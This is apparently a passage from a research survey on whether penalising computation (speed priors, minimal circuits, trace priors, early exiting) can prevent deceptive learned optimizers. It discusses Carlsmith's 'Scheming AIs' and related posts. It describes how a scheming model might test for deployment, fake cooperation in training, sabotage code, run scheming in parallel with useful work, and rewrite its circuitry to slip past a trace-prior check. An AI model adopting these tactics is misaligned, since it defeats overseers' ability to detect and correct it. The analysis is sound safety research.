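The crossing also depends on counting gates. A program on an ordinary computer can store a huge table and read a single entry, so its running time hardly grows with the number of entries. A circuit uses all its gates on every input, and every stored entry adds to its size. With 20,000 tasks, the fastest program might still look up the answer while the smallest circuit learns it. In a later discussion, a commenter who made this distinction agreed that a lookup table always beats meta-learning if a program can choose which parts of its memory to use. Hubinger's argument is therefore stronger for minimal circuits than for the fastest programs, although his post treats the two cases as nearly the same.

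Demski at first expected that a smallest circuit would never search and would instead store something like a compressed record of what a search would find. He thought this could be just as worrying, because the circuit might then follow the same policy as an agent that does search. Someone pointed out that a circuit can imitate a search with little overhead. A search that takes $2^n$ steps on an input of *n* bits unrolls into a circuit with on the order of $n2^n$ gates, about the same as a table of all the answers. The circuit is smaller than the table if the search is faster than that, and larger if it is slower. For 100 bits, a search that takes $n^3$ steps unrolls into roughly 20 million gates, while a full table needs on the order of $10^{32}$. But this compares searching only with complete memorization, so it doesn't answer Shah's point about heuristics.

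### What counts as an inner search

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave two reasons to expect trained models to search internally: search generalizes well, and it is a relatively simple procedure. *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or similar options. Such a system can have a short description, but ranking circuits by gate count doesn't favor short descriptions, so these reasons don't apply to the smallest circuit. The case for inner learning in that circuit rests on the number and variety of tasks.

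*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argues that when developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, it is generally better to do most of the optimization during training and leave the model with finely tuned heuristics. The search for a smallest circuit is the extreme case, because it compares every possible circuit and nobody counts the computation this would take. This supports Shah's view, but even heavily trained heuristics have limits. The post mentions chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs at the time combined learned heuristics with an explicit search through possible moves.

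A 2022 post, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, argues against the assumption for modern networks. It considers a network that can perform at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step, or 5 billion in total, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. If evaluating one option took 500 million operations, a search could evaluate at most ten options, and the network could not use those operations to improve a policy that acts without searching. The post predicts that gradient descent will find a loose bundle of heuristics instead. The main exception is a task with few regularities, such as finding a way through a random maze, where searching may take little computation compared with the alternatives.

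When a reader asked how this fitted with Hubinger's result, the author replied that the two were mostly independent. Hubinger asks whether penalizing computation can completely rule out deception, which calls for a worst-case analysis, while the post is about what usually happens. The author also noted that gradient descent doesn't select for small circuits, because the network's size is fixed and training favors small weights instead. The author suspected that a version of Hubinger's proof would work for that preference too, so the disagreement is about the premise.

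Much of the discussion under the post was about what "search" means. The author meant a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best, which Demski calls selection. Wentworth meant any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. People solving hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. This is search by Wentworth's definition but barely qualifies under the author's.

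Hubinger's proof needs neither definition, so showing that listing candidates is inefficient would not refute it. The proof requires only that the circuit construct policies from its input, and that the policies it can construct include harmful ones. For example, Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard way to solve systems of equations, can fit a straight line to a set of points without trying any candidates. A circuit that did this would be learning from its input, but it could learn only a line, which cannot encode an agent. So even a proof that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks learns internally would not show whether it can learn anything dangerous.

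### Evidence from trained networks

Hubinger suggests that inner learning could arise without anyone designing a meta-learning task. He cites Ortega and colleagues, who argue that this can happen when a model of limited capacity learns from a single source of data. A reader objected that their proof shows only how one source can be equivalent to a sequence of several, and doesn't involve a model that searches. Hubinger agreed about the proof but took their broader point to be that a model can learn a learning algorithm even when its task doesn't explicitly require one.

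In experiments, researchers have trained recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, on bandit problems. In these problems, a player must find out which of several slot machines pays best. Once trained, the networks try the machines and then favor the better ones, even though their weights stay fixed. Commenters on *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* disputed how much this shows. One thought a bandit algorithm that updates its estimates was probably benign and wasn't sure it deserved the name "search", but also drew the general lesson that restrictions on the outer optimizer may not apply to the processes it produces.

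Transformers, the networks behind current language models, provide more evidence. Researchers have trained them to learn new tasks, again without changing any weights, from examples in their input. In some small transformers, the layers carry out something close to gradient descent on those examples. One researcher, who had argued that explicit internal optimization would be prohibitively difficult for a network, conceded that a result of this kind refuted the claim. The researcher still doubted that such a process produces most of a transformer's output, and thought that gradient descent aimed at prediction was much less dangerous than a powerful planner.

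Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before answering, and may try and abandon approaches along the way. Each new piece of text requires another pass through the network, so the models can search over thousands of passes even if no search takes place within any single pass. One participant in a later discussion found this ironic, because Shah had argued that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, while OpenAI's o-series models appeared to benefit from it.

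These cases show that training can produce networks that learn while they run. They give only limited support to Hubinger's first assumption, because gradient descent didn't select these networks for having few gates, and a smaller circuit might do the same tasks by other means. They don't bear on his second assumption, since none of them involves a learned policy that worked against its task.

### Passing the guarantee on

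In 2021 Christiano called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his original question. The argument also led him to ask more narrowly whether the search for small circuits itself causes the problem. In Hubinger's example, the immediate cause is the inner learning. The outer search picks a learner because the learner is small, but doesn't control what it finds. If the outer search is otherwise harmless, the remedy would be to make the inner learner take the same precautions as the outer search. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

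Christiano sketched how it might work. Suppose a model *M* forecasts events so far in the future that nobody can check its answers. To make a forecast, *M* trains an inner model *X* on a small dataset and reports what *X* predicts. The people judging *M* have little evidence for the forecast except that *X* did well on that dataset. Suppose also that researchers had found a safe training method that produced equally good results, perhaps by heavily penalizing the computation in one part of a model. *M* could use this method to train another inner model, *X\**. Where *X* and *X\** disagree, judges who understand the reasons for safe training will trust *X\** more, so *M* scores better by training its inner models safely.

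This requires a safe method that performs as well as the unsafe one, and judges who know why it matters. Christiano thought it totally unclear whether a penalty on computation could work this way at every level. He only wanted to show that Hubinger's counterexample was no reason to abandon such penalties.

In 2022 James Lucassen, mentored by Hubinger, looked for a prior that is a fixed point, meaning that the search procedure it ranks highest uses the same prior to choose among its own candidates. He wanted the prior's guarantee to hold for the procedure's choice too. He reported that roughly none of his attempts worked.

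The cost of a simple search shows what he was up against. Suppose it considers *n* candidate algorithms. Each takes *m* steps to propose, *f* to run and *l* to score, and the chosen algorithm then takes $f^*$ steps to produce the answer. The total is

$$n(m+f+l)+f^*$$

If a search tries 1,000 candidate algorithms and spends 100 steps proposing each one, 1,000 running it and 100 scoring it, it takes 1.2 million steps in total. The chosen algorithm's 1,000 steps are less than 0.1 per cent of that. Replacing it with one that is twice as fast saves only 500 steps, so a penalty on total steps puts almost no pressure on the part that might be deceptive.

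Lucassen's first attempt used a toy search called dovetailing, which runs a growing list of programs in turn, a few steps at a time, until one succeeds. The rate at which it adds programs sets its preference between short programs and fast ones. He hoped to find a fixed point, a rate at which the outer prior would select an inner search with the same rate. But nearly equal rates can take very different numbers of bits to specify. A ratio of 50 to 100 reduces to 1 to 2 and takes about one bit, while 50 to 99 takes about 12. A small change in the outer prior can therefore select a very different inner search, and Lucassen saw little hope of a stable fixed point.

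Lucassen also tried restricting circuits to trees, in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate. He reasoned that a tree cannot share parts between tasks, so it must contain a separate solution for each one, and the tree can only be minimal if every solution is minimal. This argument is only a sketch, and it overlooks that the same gates can do different tasks on different occasions, even in a tree, if the input specifies the task. The restriction can also make circuits much larger. If a computation uses each intermediate result twice at 30 successive levels, a tree must compute the first result about a billion times. Lucassen suspected that such circuits would be too large to generalize well.

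Another proposal was to give the model a tool that runs and scores candidate algorithms, and to count the tool's steps only lightly, so that the penalty would fall mostly on the algorithm the model finally chooses. In the example above, not counting those steps at all reduces the total to 101,000, but 100,000 of the remaining steps go to proposing candidates. The penalty would then favor algorithms that are quick to propose, which may just mean simple ones. A model might also run other computations through the tool as if they were candidates, which would lower its penalty.

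Lucassen's last main proposal was to have the model output any learning procedure it would use, so that the trainers could run it in the open and penalize only the final algorithm. The difficulty is choosing what input to give the model when it writes the procedure. Given the actual question, it can work out the answer in advance and output a procedure that just prints it, but with no input it cannot adapt the procedure to the task.

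*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, another project that Hubinger mentored, also penalizes only the final algorithm but tries to measure its running time from outside the model. The author proposes retraining a copy of the model to stop just before the final algorithm starts, then subtracting the copy's running time from the original's. In the example, that gives 1,201,000 − 1,200,000, or 1,000 steps. Finding the right stopping point would take several extra rounds of training every time the trainers evaluate the model. The copy must also search in the same order as the original, and the method fails if the model alternates between running several candidates. The author presents the method as a sign that a solution may exist in principle and acknowledges that it takes too much compute to use.

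The same post gives a reason to be suspicious of any fast training method that seems to reliably find the smallest circuit for every task. Santhanam showed in 2020 that, under an unproved conjecture, the difficulty of finding smallest circuits is closely tied to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Private-key cryptography needs these functions, so if the conjecture is true, the existence of such a training method would imply that private-key cryptography is impossible. A practical method would probably have to settle for circuits that are close to the smallest, and the extra size might be enough to hold a deceptive policy.

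## Penalising computation to prevent deception

Developers cannot search for the smallest circuit, but they can still make use of the pruning argument by adding a penalty for computation to whatever training minimizes. A deceptive model spends computation on deciding to cooperate and on checking whether training is over, so even a modest penalty might tip the balance towards an honest one. In symbols, training would look for the program *P* with the lowest total

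$$\text{loss}(P) + \lambda\,\kappa(P)$$

where κ measures the computation *P* uses and λ is the price of a unit of it.

Hubinger reviewed the case for such penalties in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) and judged them by three tests. A penalty must favor good models over bad ones, developers must be able to apply it without falling behind competitors, and the models it selects must work on unseen inputs. He calls all of these penalties "the speed prior", though they penalize quite different things.

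| What κ counts | Formula | What it favors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | number of gates | circuits that reuse their parts | the smallest network that fits the data may generalize badly |
| Depth | gates on the longest chain from input to output | wide, shallow circuits | scheming in parallel with the real work is free |
| Maximum steps | $\max_x t(P,x)$ | programs that are quick on their hardest input | easy inputs leave time to spare |
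| Average steps | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,t(P,x)$ | programs that stop as soon as they can | the program must be able to stop early |

Here *t*(*P*, *x*) is the number of steps *P* takes on input *x*, and *D* is the distribution of training inputs.

### Maximum and average computation

Paul Colognese, whom Hubinger mentored, argued in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022) that developers should penalize the average number of steps a program takes across inputs. Suppose 90 per cent of inputs are easy and need 100 steps, while the rest need 1,000. An honest program has a maximum of 1,000 and an average of 190. A program that also uses 500 steps for deceptive reasoning on every easy input has an average of 640, but its maximum is still 1,000, so a penalty on the maximum would be the same for both programs.

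Colognese counts as misbehavior any computation that does not contribute to performance, which includes idling as well as scheming. Under that definition, misbehavior almost automatically raises the average. His conclusion also requires that, for each misbehaving program, the search could find an honest one that does the same useful work and nothing else. He hopes that a sufficiently varied set of candidates would contain such programs, but grants that it might not. The pruning argument has the same gap because of entangled circuits.

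Like a circuit, an ordinary network does the same amount of computation on every input, so its average computation equals its maximum. Penalising the average requires a network that can stop early, and Colognese sketches two designs for one.

- In *pondering*, the network runs several times on one input and passes notes from each run to the next. Training starts with few runs and allows more until performance is good enough. A second model can learn to predict how many runs each input needs.
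- In *early exiting*, the hidden layers have outputs of their own, and the loss penalizes answers that come from later layers.

Pondering and early exiting both look efficient enough to use. With pondering, though, each additional run adds a large block of computation, so training may jump straight from a network that cannot do the task to one that can both do it and scheme. Early exiting adds computation in smaller steps, but someone has to choose how heavily to penalize late answers, and too heavy a penalty discourages computation the task needs. An already deceptive model could also sabotage its own early layers so that training allows it more computation. Colognese offers these methods as sketches, without experiments. He points out that developers already want fast models because they are cheaper to run, so they might need little persuading to adopt this safety measure.

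### Why speed alone rewards memorization

A penalty that counts only speed favors storing all the training answers, as an excessive linear penalty on running time does, and stored answers don't help with new questions. A penalty on depth hardly discourages a large table, because a circuit can pick one entry out of a million with about 20 levels of selectors, one for each bit of the entry's address. Hubinger describes a related failure for loops. If no training example needed more than 50 rounds of a loop, a program with 50 rounds written out and no test for when to stop runs faster, but it fails on inputs that need more rounds.

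His main example is a simulation of balls bouncing around in a box. Suppose that in training each ball only ever hits its near neighbors. A general collision rule is the shortest to write down, but it requires checking every pair. With 1,000 balls there are 499,500 pairs, and if each ball has six neighbors, only 3,000 of those are pairs of neighbors. A speed penalty therefore favors a program that checks only those 3,000. Once the balls mix, that program lets balls that were not neighbors in training pass through one another.

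The severity of this problem depends on the task and on how speed is measured. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* noted that when the intended rule is easy enough, such as reporting the last bit of the input, computing it takes less depth than any table. Hubinger replied that realistic tasks are not that easy. The commenter also suggested measuring how long signals take to travel along wires in three-dimensional space, where gates and wires cannot overlap. The distance across a table then grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of entries, so looking up an entry in a table of a billion takes on the order of 1,000 steps instead of 30. Hubinger thought this was basically a gate count in another form, and gate counts do penalize big tables.

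Penalizing the number of gates creates a different problem for real networks. As researchers enlarge a network, its errors on new data often fall, then rise, then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The rise peaks near the size at which the network first fits its training data perfectly, which is also where a search for the smallest network that fits would stop. Hubinger takes this as concrete evidence against penalizing total computation. A commenter objected that these experiments vary the network's width but not its depth, so the time from input to output barely changes. Hubinger similarly replies that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so developers could probably penalize depth without losing much performance. But depth is the measure that a lookup table satisfies most easily, and penalizing it still allows scheming that runs in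 parallel with the useful work.

It is unclear how well speed-limited models would predict the world in general. The laws of quantum mechanics fit on a page but take an enormous amount of computation to simulate, which suggests that physics is simple to describe but slow to compute. Brains are complex to describe but faster to compute, since they have a lot of memory, their serial computation is slow, and evolution had reason to save energy. A speed prior might therefore model people better than it models particles.

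### Trading speed against simplicity

A preference for short programs counteracts memorization, and neural networks seem to have one already. Developers who penalized computation would therefore get a mixture of preferences for speed and simplicity. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), by an anonymous author, argues that a suitable mixture disfavors deception, and compares three toy programs to show why. All three contain the same search procedure and knowledge of the world.

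The honest program stores a procedure for identifying what the current task rewards, and pursues that. The *simple deceiver* stores only the simplest goal. On every input it reasons that reaching the outside world would serve this goal, that it must first pass training, and that it therefore has to find out what training rewards. The *fast deceiver* stores both goals and a test for whether training is over. The test could look for something that never appears in training, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to have factored.

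| Program | Description, beyond the shared parts | Time per input, beyond the shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | $G$ | $t_G$ |
| Simple deceiver | $S + J$ | $t_J + t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{out}}$ |
| Fast deceiver | $G + S + D$ | $t_G + t_D$ |

*G* is the length in bits of the procedure for identifying the rewarded goal, *S* the length of the simplest goal, *J* the length of the code for planning across the task and the outside world together, and *D* the length of the test for deployment. The goal-identifying procedure takes time $t_G$ to run, the joint planning code $t_J$, and the deployment test $t_D$. Rediscovering what training rewards takes $t_{\text{find}}$, and planning for the outside world takes $t_{\text{out}}$.

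The fast deceiver has everything the honest program has and a test on top, so it is both longer and slower and loses under any mixture. It does not lose by much, because a test can be short and quick. The simple deceiver is shorter than the honest program if *G* is greater than *S* + *J*, but it is slower. If a step of running time counts as λ bits, the honest program wins when

$$\lambda\,(t_J + t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{out}} - t_G) > G - S - J$$

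(The corresponding inequality in the post points the wrong way, against the argument around it.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the deceiver has a description 4,800 bits shorter than the honest program's but needs 2 million more steps per input. At one bit per 100 steps, its extra time counts as 20,000 bits, and the honest program wins easily. At one bit per 1,000 steps, the extra time counts as only 2,000 bits, and the deceiver wins. They tie at about one bit per 417 steps. The result therefore depends on how many steps count as one bit, which nobody has measured for any real training process. Hubinger's first objection is that once simplicity counts for something, it is very hard to know whether the honest program saves enough time to offset its extra length.

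The anonymous author expects that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates. The author proposes starting training with very little thinking time and increasing it slowly until the model does well. The honest program should succeed first, because the simple deceiver has to do the same work as well as its own planning. The author calls the intuition about storage vague, and suggests that researchers could use existing models to estimate the trade-off between storage and computation.

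Commenters raised several objections to the comparison. One argued that a capable model has to work out what people want anyway, so $t_{\text{find}}$ would add almost nothing to a deceiver's computation. The author replied that an honest model could then store "do whatever people here seem to want" instead of the long description, while a model with the goal of making paperclips would still have to reason from that goal to pleasing its overseers. Another commenter doubted that training builds a general search engine that can be given different goals. The author thought the argument would hold without that assumption, since a goal spread over many heuristics takes even more space to duplicate, but the two did not resolve the disagreement.

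In a third example, someone trains a model to guard diamonds and judges it by what the cameras show, and it learns to fool the cameras. The author agreed that no speed penalty would prevent this, which shows a limit of the whole approach. The model pursues exactly what training rewarded, so it has no hidden goal to reason about and is not deceptive in the stricter sense, even though it misleads its owners.

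Hubinger's second objection is that a model with memory that persists between inputs needs to work out its strategy only once. Spread over a million inputs, the deceiver's 2 million extra steps average two per input. At one bit per 100 steps, the penalty falls from 20,000 bits to 0.02, plus a small penalty for looking up the stored strategy. The anonymous author accepts this and recommends avoiding models with such memory. Without it, a model could store its strategy only in its weights, and would then be penalised for the description it had avoided. Hubinger's remaining objection, which also applies to minimal circuits, is that a fast learner may itself find slow and simple policies.

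Hubinger prefers counting gates to counting the steps of a program because it avoids having to choose how much speed should count against simplicity. Infinitely many programs finish within a given number of steps, so speed alone can't determine how to spread weight among them. The designer must add some measure of length and decide how much it counts. Only finitely many circuits on a given set of inputs have a given number of gates. A gate count is also a rough description length, so it already includes a trade-off between speed and simplicity that needs no tuning. It is unknown whether this trade-off disfavors deception, and Hubinger says he has no strong reason to expect either answer.

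### Getting a model to report what it knows

The same arithmetic came up in a more specific problem in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report, where Christiano, Xu and Ajeya Cotra asked how to train a model to report information that the people judging its answers lack. In their example, a model predicts what security cameras will show, and its internal calculations may include the fact that a thief has put a photograph in front of the lens. Developers attach a *reporter* that answers questions about the scene, and train it on cases where people can tell the right answer.

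Two reporters would do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has concluded and puts it into words. The *human imitator* works out what a person looking at the same evidence would believe and gives that as its answer. Only the direct translator is useful when the person would be wrong. Hubinger quotes the report's reason for hope: the imitator has to run a person's entire model of the world to answer a single question, while the translator only looks something up. A penalty on computation might therefore select the translator.

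The report argues that the translator keeps its advantage even when the predictor is very capable and its model of the world is larger than any person's and takes longer to consult. Its reasoning is that neither reporter can do perfect inference in any finite case, so each becomes more accurate with more computation, and the translator can use computation the predictor has already done.

Hubinger considers this very fragile. It requires questions so hard that the imitator cannot always get a person's beliefs right within its limits, even on the training data. The translator also has to beat every other way of producing good answers, including ones that nobody has thought of. And since selecting for speed alone would favour a lookup table, the designer has to select for simplicity too, and the translator does worst on simplicity. Suppose the translator takes a million bits to describe and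 a million steps to run, while the imitator takes 10,000 bits and a billion steps. With a penalty of one bit per 1,000 steps, the totals are 1,001,000 for the translator and 1,010,000 for the imitator, so the translator wins. If its description were one per cent longer, it would lose. A predictor whose concepts are unlike ours could need a far longer translation. The report claimed only that its authors could not rule out a dataset on which the translator's advantage in computation is large enough.

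### Penalizing gates that never change

A penalty could also aim at the decision to defect instead of the total amount of computation. In the simplest case, a deceptive circuit has a gate that outputs 0 on every training input and 1 when the time comes to turn on its users. *Training trace priors* rank circuits by what their gates do during training, and the simplest version counts gates that never change:

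$$\kappa(C) = \#\{\,g \in C : g(x) \text{ is the same for every training input } x\,\}$$

A designer who uses this measure wants any constant result stored as a constant. A penalty on depth has a similar effect, but only along the longest path. For example, a circuit ten gates deep can include a constant calculation nine gates deep beside the main path without getting any deeper. A trace prior would remove that calculation. Unlike a depth penalty, a trace prior does not penalise long calculations if every gate sometimes changes, so it does not favour replacing them with a table. But it has the same problem with the bouncing balls, because gates for collisions that never occur in training never change. For the same reason, it would remove an honest emergency check if training contained no emergencies.

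The measure is also easy to evade. Suppose a circuit should output *f*, and a harmful version reverses the answer when features *a* and *b* occur together, which never happens in training. Written in the obvious way, the circuit has a gate for "*a* and *b*" that is always 0. But it could compute

$$(a \wedge (f \oplus b)) \;\vee\; (\neg a \wedge f)$$

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is 1. If *a* is 0, this gives *f*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, it also gives *f*. If both are 1, it gives the opposite. As long as *a*, *b* and *f* vary enough in training, every gate changes, and the harmful circuit scores as well as the honest one. It does take more gates than outputting *f* directly, so adding a penalty on size would separate them again. A trace prior seems most useful as a supplement to a size penalty, for cases where the harmful decision happens to sit in one place.

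One argument for penalising computation is that it might lead a circuit that learns to favor complicated policies. If the circuit has a fixed workspace for running policies, a simple policy would leave some wires idle, never changing. The penalty discourages such waste, so the circuit might come to favor policies complicated enough to use the whole workspace. This would counter the pull towards simple goals that Hubinger describes in his argument about inner learning, though a complicated goal is not especially likely to be the intended one either.

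### A maze with fire escapes

In 2022, another project that Hubinger mentored explored these ideas with a maze game. The maze has an ordinary route to the exit and several fire doors. Behind each door is a straight tunnel out that is always longer than the ordinary route, so using it takes a simpler rule but more steps. The doors represent opportunities to defect. One kind of model avoids them because it has learned what fire escapes are for. Another has only learned to avoid red doors marked "exit", so it would walk through a yellow one. A deceptive model takes the ordinary route throughout training and uses the fire doors afterwards.

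The proposed loss adds the model's final distance from the exit, the length of the tunnel if the model used one, and a penalty for each step. In a maze with a 60-step route, a model that walks 10 steps to a door and 100 through the tunnel would score 210, while the proper route scores 60. But the loss penalises the tunnel even without the penalty for steps. A deceptive model that behaves well in training also walks the same 60 steps as an honest one, so the step penalty separates them only if it also counts the steps they take to think. The project deliberately blurred walking and thinking because the maze was meant as an aid to intuition, and it reported no trained models or measurements.

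The project used the maze to test an idea for keeping inner learners fast. Developers would sometimes give the model a whole maze and sometimes one with the first part of the route drawn in. The model might then learn quick habits for finishing mazes and combine them to solve a full one without searching. The project classed the idea as a failure because some tasks do not divide into easier pieces, and a model could use its habits on partial mazes while still searching on full ones. In an unfamiliar maze, it might have no suitable habit.

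### How much reasoning deception needs

All these proposals assume that scheming takes enough computation for training to select against it. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith divides this computation into parts. A model must first decide that doing well in training serves its longer-term goal. It must then keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape or seize power. It may also undermine its developers before such a chance arises, for instance by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and then it has to conceal what it did.

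He thinks the decision is probably easy for a capable model. For a rough estimate, he imagines a 1,000-layer network that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the model spends ten of those steps deciding to cooperate and only then starts useful work, scheming uses about 0.1 per cent of the computation.

Carlsmith compares this with the parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. He supposes that at most 1 per cent of a trillion-parameter model stores concepts as complex as honesty, and that there are at least 10,000 of them. Each then takes no more than a million parameters, or 0.0001 per cent of the model. Even this overestimates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty in order to fake it. It saves only the difference between the parameters needed to point to one concept and those needed to point to another. Fifty bits are enough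 to point to any of $2^{50}$ concepts, so at one parameter per bit the saving is at most about 50 parameters.

Carlsmith concludes that the penalty for the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal. Although 0.1 per cent is a thousand times 0.0001 per cent, the first is a share of computation and the second a share of parameters, so comparing them requires an exchange rate, as it did for the three cartoon programs. The 0.1 per cent may also be too high. A network can do many things at once in each layer, so ten steps of planning could run alongside the useful work and occupy a small part of the width. Carlsmith mentions this possibility and adds that models with memory would not have to decide afresh each time. He considers the effects of the extra reasoning and the simpler goal both small enough to be outweighed by accidents such as when developers happen to stop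 training.

He adds that scheming takes less computation if the model stores "do well in training" as a settled rule instead of deriving it each time. But if the rule produces good behavior, further training might strengthen the rule and discard the goal that led to it, which could end the scheming.

Looking for an opportunity to defect may take much more reasoning than deciding to wait for one. Carlsmith compares the search to planning a coup in a state where the police watch everyone, control much of the news and keep inviting people to join fake conspiracies. A model that reasons too much about whether an opportunity is real will do worse at its task, and training will penalise it. A model that waits for an unmistakable opportunity may meanwhile help its developers make models safe. Early sabotage is harder still, just as it is harder for a spy to wreck a project than to pass for a loyal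 employee. But these difficulties shrink if the model is much more capable than the people and systems watching it.

Developers can therefore increase the computation that deception requires without reducing the computation available for honest work. Colognese and Carlsmith both point out that tests and traps force a deceptive model to do more computation to avoid them. A speed penalty then penalises deception more heavily.

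Carlsmith also suggests limiting how much computation a model can use and making it plan in text that people can read. The effect depends on how much text the model is allowed to write. If the reasoning behind a deceptive answer takes 50 words, it uses 0.5 per cent of a 10,000-word limit and 25 per cent of a 200-word limit. The smaller limit would put real pressure on a schemer that has to write down its plans, but it would also remove most of the reasoning that makes the model useful on hard problems. A model that can choose its strategy within a single pass through the network would not need to write those 50 words at all.

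## How a trained network differs from a universal prior

Every network has a built-in limit on computation, even if developers don't add a penalty for using it. nostalgebraist's objection that practical limits on running time exclude simulated worlds was weak when applied to a speed prior with a logarithmic penalty. It is very strong when applied to a trained network, because the limit is absolute and because training would be very unlikely to find a simulated world even if one fit within it.

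### Running time

A language model produces each token (a word or piece of a word) in a single pass through its layers, with roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight in use. A model that uses $10^{12}$ weights performs about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations per token, or $2 \times 10^{20}$ over $10^8$ tokens, which take 12 days at 100 tokens a second. Looking back over a very long text adds to this, perhaps severalfold. At 100 tokens a second, the model would need about $10^{98}$ years to match the $10^{120}$ steps of the simulated world in the comparison of speed penalties.

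That world's running time was invented, and a defender of the argument could propose a world that takes less computation to simulate. Suppose that its physics takes no computation, that $10^{20}$ creatures are alive at any time, that each takes one operation per second to simulate, and that intelligence evolves in four billion years. Even with these absurdly favorable assumptions, simulating the world until intelligence evolves takes about $10^{37}$ operations.

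Many systems now run for much longer than it takes to produce a single answer. Reasoning models write at length before they reply. In an agent loop, a program calls the model repeatedly and feeds back the results of its actions, sometimes with many copies running in parallel. Some designs also run the same layers several times before producing a token, which adds computation without adding weights. The table uses generous assumptions for all of these.

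| System | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | $10^3$ | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Long written reasoning | $10^6$ | $2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| One agent working for 12 days | $10^8$ | $2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| The same agent, with every layer run 100 times | $10^8$ | $2 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 10,000 such agents | $10^{12}$ | $2 \times 10^{26}$ |
| The absurdly cheap inhabited world | – | $10^{37}$ |
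| The inhabited world in the earlier example | – | $10^{120}$ |

Ten thousand agents with repeated layers fall short of the cheap world by a factor of 50 billion.

These totals also overstate how much of a world's history the network could simulate, because most of its operations happen in parallel and a world's history has to be computed in order. In a standard transformer, each layer reads what the layer below has computed for the current token and earlier ones. The model can therefore run a chain of dependent steps only as long as its stack of layers before it has to write a token and read it back. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits. To run the Game of Life on a grid of a million cells, the model would need about 60,000 tokens to write down one state of the grid, so $10^8$ tokens would cover about 1,700 states. If the layers could advance the grid by 50 ticks between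 written states, the world would reach tick 85,000.

An agent that can run programs avoids this bottleneck, since it can start a simulator on an ordinary computer. But 100,000 chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, would complete only about $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations in a year, and simulating the low-compute world would take three billion times as many.

The limit is tightest in pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict existing text. The model cannot write out intermediate steps and read them back, because every token it reads comes from the document. A model with a hundred layers and ten sequential operations per layer can perform about a thousand dependent steps, however long the document is. The simulated world would have to produce a civilization, and that civilization would have to predict the next token, all within those thousand steps.

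Even a simulated world that fit within a fixed limit on computation would be at a disadvantage. In a forum discussion of a prior that penalizes computation, one participant was 97 per cent confident that running an algorithm inside a simulated machine at least doubles the computation it takes, and 75 per cent confident that evolving life in a simulated universe slows the algorithm egregiously. If the computation doubles, agents in that world have half as many operations for their forecasts as a direct predictor has.

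### Storage

A network's size is much less of an obstacle. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu's largest estimate for a program containing a world with agents was 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. Even if each of the network's $10^{12}$ weights stored only one usable bit, it could hold 125 million copies of that program. The rules of the Game of Life take only a few gates per cell, and a network can apply them across the whole grid by sharing weights.

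A network doesn't have time to simulate a world from simple rules until agents evolve, but it has so much room that it might instead store a late state of the world, with its inhabitants already in place. If the relevant part of that state took a billion bits, it would still fit easily. But the simulator got its weight in the universal prior from being short, and a billion-bit description of particular agents isn't short. The training data would have to supply those bits, and nothing in the data would favor agents from an alien world over a direct way of predicting text.

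### A cap without a price

A network's computation is capped but not penalized. The network performs its $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations for every token, whether they help or not, and the training loss measures only how good the predictions are. If the useful work occupies 99 per cent of the network, the remaining 1 per cent provides 20 billion operations per token for anything else. The training loss adds no penalty for using them, whereas a linear penalty of one bit per trillion steps would reach two million bits over $10^8$ tokens, enough to eliminate almost any program.

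This is why the limit that excludes evolved worlds gives little support to the pruning argument. That argument removed scheming from the smallest circuit because every gate counted toward the circuit's size. In a fixed network, reasoning about whether to cooperate affects the loss only if it uses capacity that would otherwise have improved the predictions. Competition for capacity does exist, and it is probably strong in a small network trained on a lot of data. Nobody has measured how strongly it would act against a small amount of strategic reasoning.

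One commenter in a 2024 discussion expected speed to matter less and simplicity to matter more as networks grow, because larger networks can implement algorithms that take more computation. The commenter also argued that larger networks must come closer to preferring simple explanations, since they generalize better. If that is right, larger networks are more like the universal prior in this respect, although no network of plausible size could fit $10^{37}$ operations.

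Written reasoning is partly an exception, because training a model to answer briefly penalizes every token it writes, but not the computation within each forward pass.

### What gradient descent can reach

The universal prior gives every program some weight from the start, so a program doesn't have to be found by search. A 1,000-bit simulator has weight $2^{-1000}$ before any data arrive, and it keeps that weight as long as it predicts the data correctly, while programs that predict incorrectly lose theirs. This is true even if every program one bit away from it prints nonsense.

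Training changes a single network in small steps. Individual steps can increase the error, but over any long stretch the network's predictions have to keep improving. A skill is therefore much easier to learn if partial versions of it already improve prediction than if it helps only when complete.

Predicting text has many such stages. With no knowledge, a model that chooses among 100,000 tokens needs about 16.6 bits to specify each one. For illustration, learning which tokens are common might reduce this to 10 bits, and taking account of the previous token might reduce it to 7. Learning grammar, facts and the habits of particular authors lowers it further. Gradient descent can build on each improvement.

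A half-built simulation of a civilization, by contrast, doesn't lower the error. The network would need the world's rules, its starting state, a rule for reading out the agents' message, and enough time steps for the agents to evolve and study the user. If any of these were missing, the output would have nothing to do with the text. Training would tend to repurpose the simulator's weights for something more useful.

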